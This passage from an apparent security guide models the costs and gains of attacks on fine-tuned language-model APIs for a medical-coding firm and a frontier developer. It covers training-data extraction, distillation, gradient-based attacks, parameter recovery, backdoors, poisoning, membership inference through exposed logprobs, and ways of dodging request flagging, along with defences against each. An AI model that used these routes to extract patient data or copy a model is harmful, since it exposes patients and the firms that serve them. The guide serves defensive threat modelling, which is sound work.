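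Suppose the firm can spend $60,000†. It chooses these controls, for a total of $52,000:

- Retraining on notes without names, dates of birth and other identifiers, for $30,000†.
- Checking that each new customer is a healthcare or billing business, for $20,000†.
- Replacing the logprobs with a label of high, medium or low confidence, for $2,000†.

Retraining is the most valuable of these. Based on the healthcare average, it pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of a breach by about half a percentage point. It won't remove every clue to a patient's identity. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 hospital records and prompted it with the openings of those records. The model reproduced 3,192 protected details, of which 2,212 were dates or ages. The researchers manually checked 200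 of the outputs and found 30 protected details that their automatic detector had missed, along with 98 other sensitive items, such as family relationships and treatments.

When it retrains the model, the firm can also calculate the training loss only on the codes, so that the model isn't directly trained to predict the notes. This costs the firm almost nothing. In a test on a public set of instructions, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that it made extracting the inputs infeasible. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the same measure reduced near-verbatim leakage, but that poisoned training data still increased the leakage of meaning. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) explains that inputs still affect the weight updates because the model uses them to predict the supervised text. For a coding model, that text includes the diagnosis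 codes, so the firm still needs to remove the identifiers.

The business check hardly burdens honest customers, because clinics and billing companies can easily show who they are. Losing the logprobs inconveniences them more, since they may use them to decide which notes a person should review, but the confidence label keeps most of that benefit.

To recalculate the cost of each attack, the firm has to find each attacker's cheapest remaining route. A rival could set up a fake clinic for $15,000†, but signing a contract would raise its expected penalty from $20,000 to $60,000†. It would be cheaper to buy 50,000 notes and their codes from a real customer, who might want $40,000† for taking the legal risk.

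| Attack and cheapest route | What changes | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction, by a customer's employee | Chance of success falls from 10% to 1%† | $45 | −$225 |
| Distillation, from bought answers | The answers cost $40,000 instead of $2,500 | $20,000 | −$17,500 |
| Gradient-based attack, by a clinic that is a genuine customer | Chance of success falls from 30% to 20%† without logprobs | −$24,500 | −$34,500 |
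| Parameter recovery, through a false clinic | Chance falls to zero; cost and penalty rise by $55,000 | −$179,600 | −$235,000 |

Data extraction now ranks first, although it no longer pays at the original price. The attack still costs an employee who already has a login only $255, including the expected penalty. Before the controls, it paid for anyone who valued the diagnosis at more than $2,550. Now the diagnosis has to be worth more than $25,500, as a politician's might be to a blackmailer. The rival makes more by training on its own synthetic notes, so it leaves the endpoint alone.

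### A frontier developer's endpoint

For a developer of one of the most capable general models, distillation ranks first even after similar controls. Suppose a foreign laboratory wants 10 million† exchanges at 6.4 cents† each, for a total of $640,000. It spends another $1 million† on labour and computing, and expects no penalty†. Success is worth $20 million† and has a 50%† chance. Training on the best open model's answers instead would gain it $5 million†. The expected advantage of copying the hosted model is therefore $3.36 million. Volume limits and identity checks, which together added about $70,900 per million exchanges in the earlier example, would add about $709,000 to the laboratory's costs here and reduce that advantage to about $2.65 million.

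The medical rival can bring a public model close to the firm's product by its own efforts. The laboratory has no such substitute, so it can pay much more for access. It also needs many more answers, because it wants a broad range of skills. In *MapSteal*, Li, Zhang and Dong (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 500 medical questions and answers, mostly collected from GPT-4.1. Its average accuracy on three medical tests rose from 45.2% to 48.9%. This gain is modest beside the one Cook's team got by training for a single task, although the training sets differed and the scores aren't directly comparable.

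Data extraction comes second for the frontier developer. Most of the training text probably comes from published sources, so the likely attacker is a copyright owner who needs evidence for a lawsuit. An individual's medical history is much less likely to be in the data, and an attacker has no clinic's customer list from which to pick targets. Extracting private conversations could still cause serious harm if the developer trained on them.

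Gradient-based attacks come third because the attacker has no public base model to use as a close surrogate, and readable jailbreaks usually take less effort. Parameter recovery is again last because what it reveals is worth little to a rival.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should first look for attackers that the table leaves out. Its four rows don't cover availability, one of the attacker goals in the NIST (2025) taxonomy. *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes prompts that make a model generate extremely long outputs. The prompts transferred well between models fine-tuned on the same data, but poorly between unrelated ones. The coding firm charges a fixed 5 cents per note, so an attacker could pay that and make it generate 4,000 tokens, worth 8 cents at an assumed $20† per million. The firm can prevent this by capping answer length, since a list of codes is short.

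The table also assumes that attackers arrive only after training. The creator of a base model could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that later helps them extract a user's fine-tuning data, as described in the work on fine-tuning open models. Someone who contributes training records could poison them. The firm should therefore check where its base model came from and who supplied its records. It should also count any administrator or engineer who can copy the records directly as a possible attacker.

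The reviewer should then test the API instead of relying on its documentation. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* that vLLM, a common program for serving models, has a setting, prompt_logprobs, that returns logprobs for text the customer supplies. If the firm had left it on, an attacker could compare those numbers with the public base model's and judge whether a particular note was in the training data. Across 11 data sets, their method identified 14.6% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Another method, in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), runs each text only once through each model. With prompt_logprobs on, testing a 500-token passage therefore takes one request to the endpoint, instead of the 500 in the earlier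 calculation.

Estimates of the number of requests needed per successful attack should include failed runs. *Blacklight* (2020) tested attacks on image classifiers and found that many had not succeeded after 100,000 requests. Suppose 30%† of attempts succeed after 1,000† requests each and the rest are abandoned after 100,000†. The average is 1,000 requests per success if only successful runs are counted, but about 234,000 if failed runs are included. Request counts can also omit some requests made during a run. The budget of 500 in Li and colleagues' *MapSteal* test counts only successful question-and-answer exchanges, with retries and invalid replies recorded separately.

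Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that flagged requests are riskier for an attacker than others, because they can lead to throttling or a suspended account. They designed attacks that triggered 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flags, though some needed many more requests in total. The coding firm can therefore flag notes that contain a patient's name but no clinical findings. An honest clinic has little reason to send one, and an employee who sends 100 of them risks losing their job.

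Finally, the threat model should name the events that will require a new version. For the coding firm, these include a new API setting, retraining on new records, a published attack that works from text alone, and its customers' logs being offered for sale. The release of a good open-weight coding model would make distillation less attractive, because the rival could use that model instead. A contract with an insurer that pays claims automatically from the firm's codes would make gradient-based attacks more attractive, because a clinic could gain much more from a few well-chosen typos if no person reads the note. The firm should re-estimate the costs and gains of that attack before it signs.
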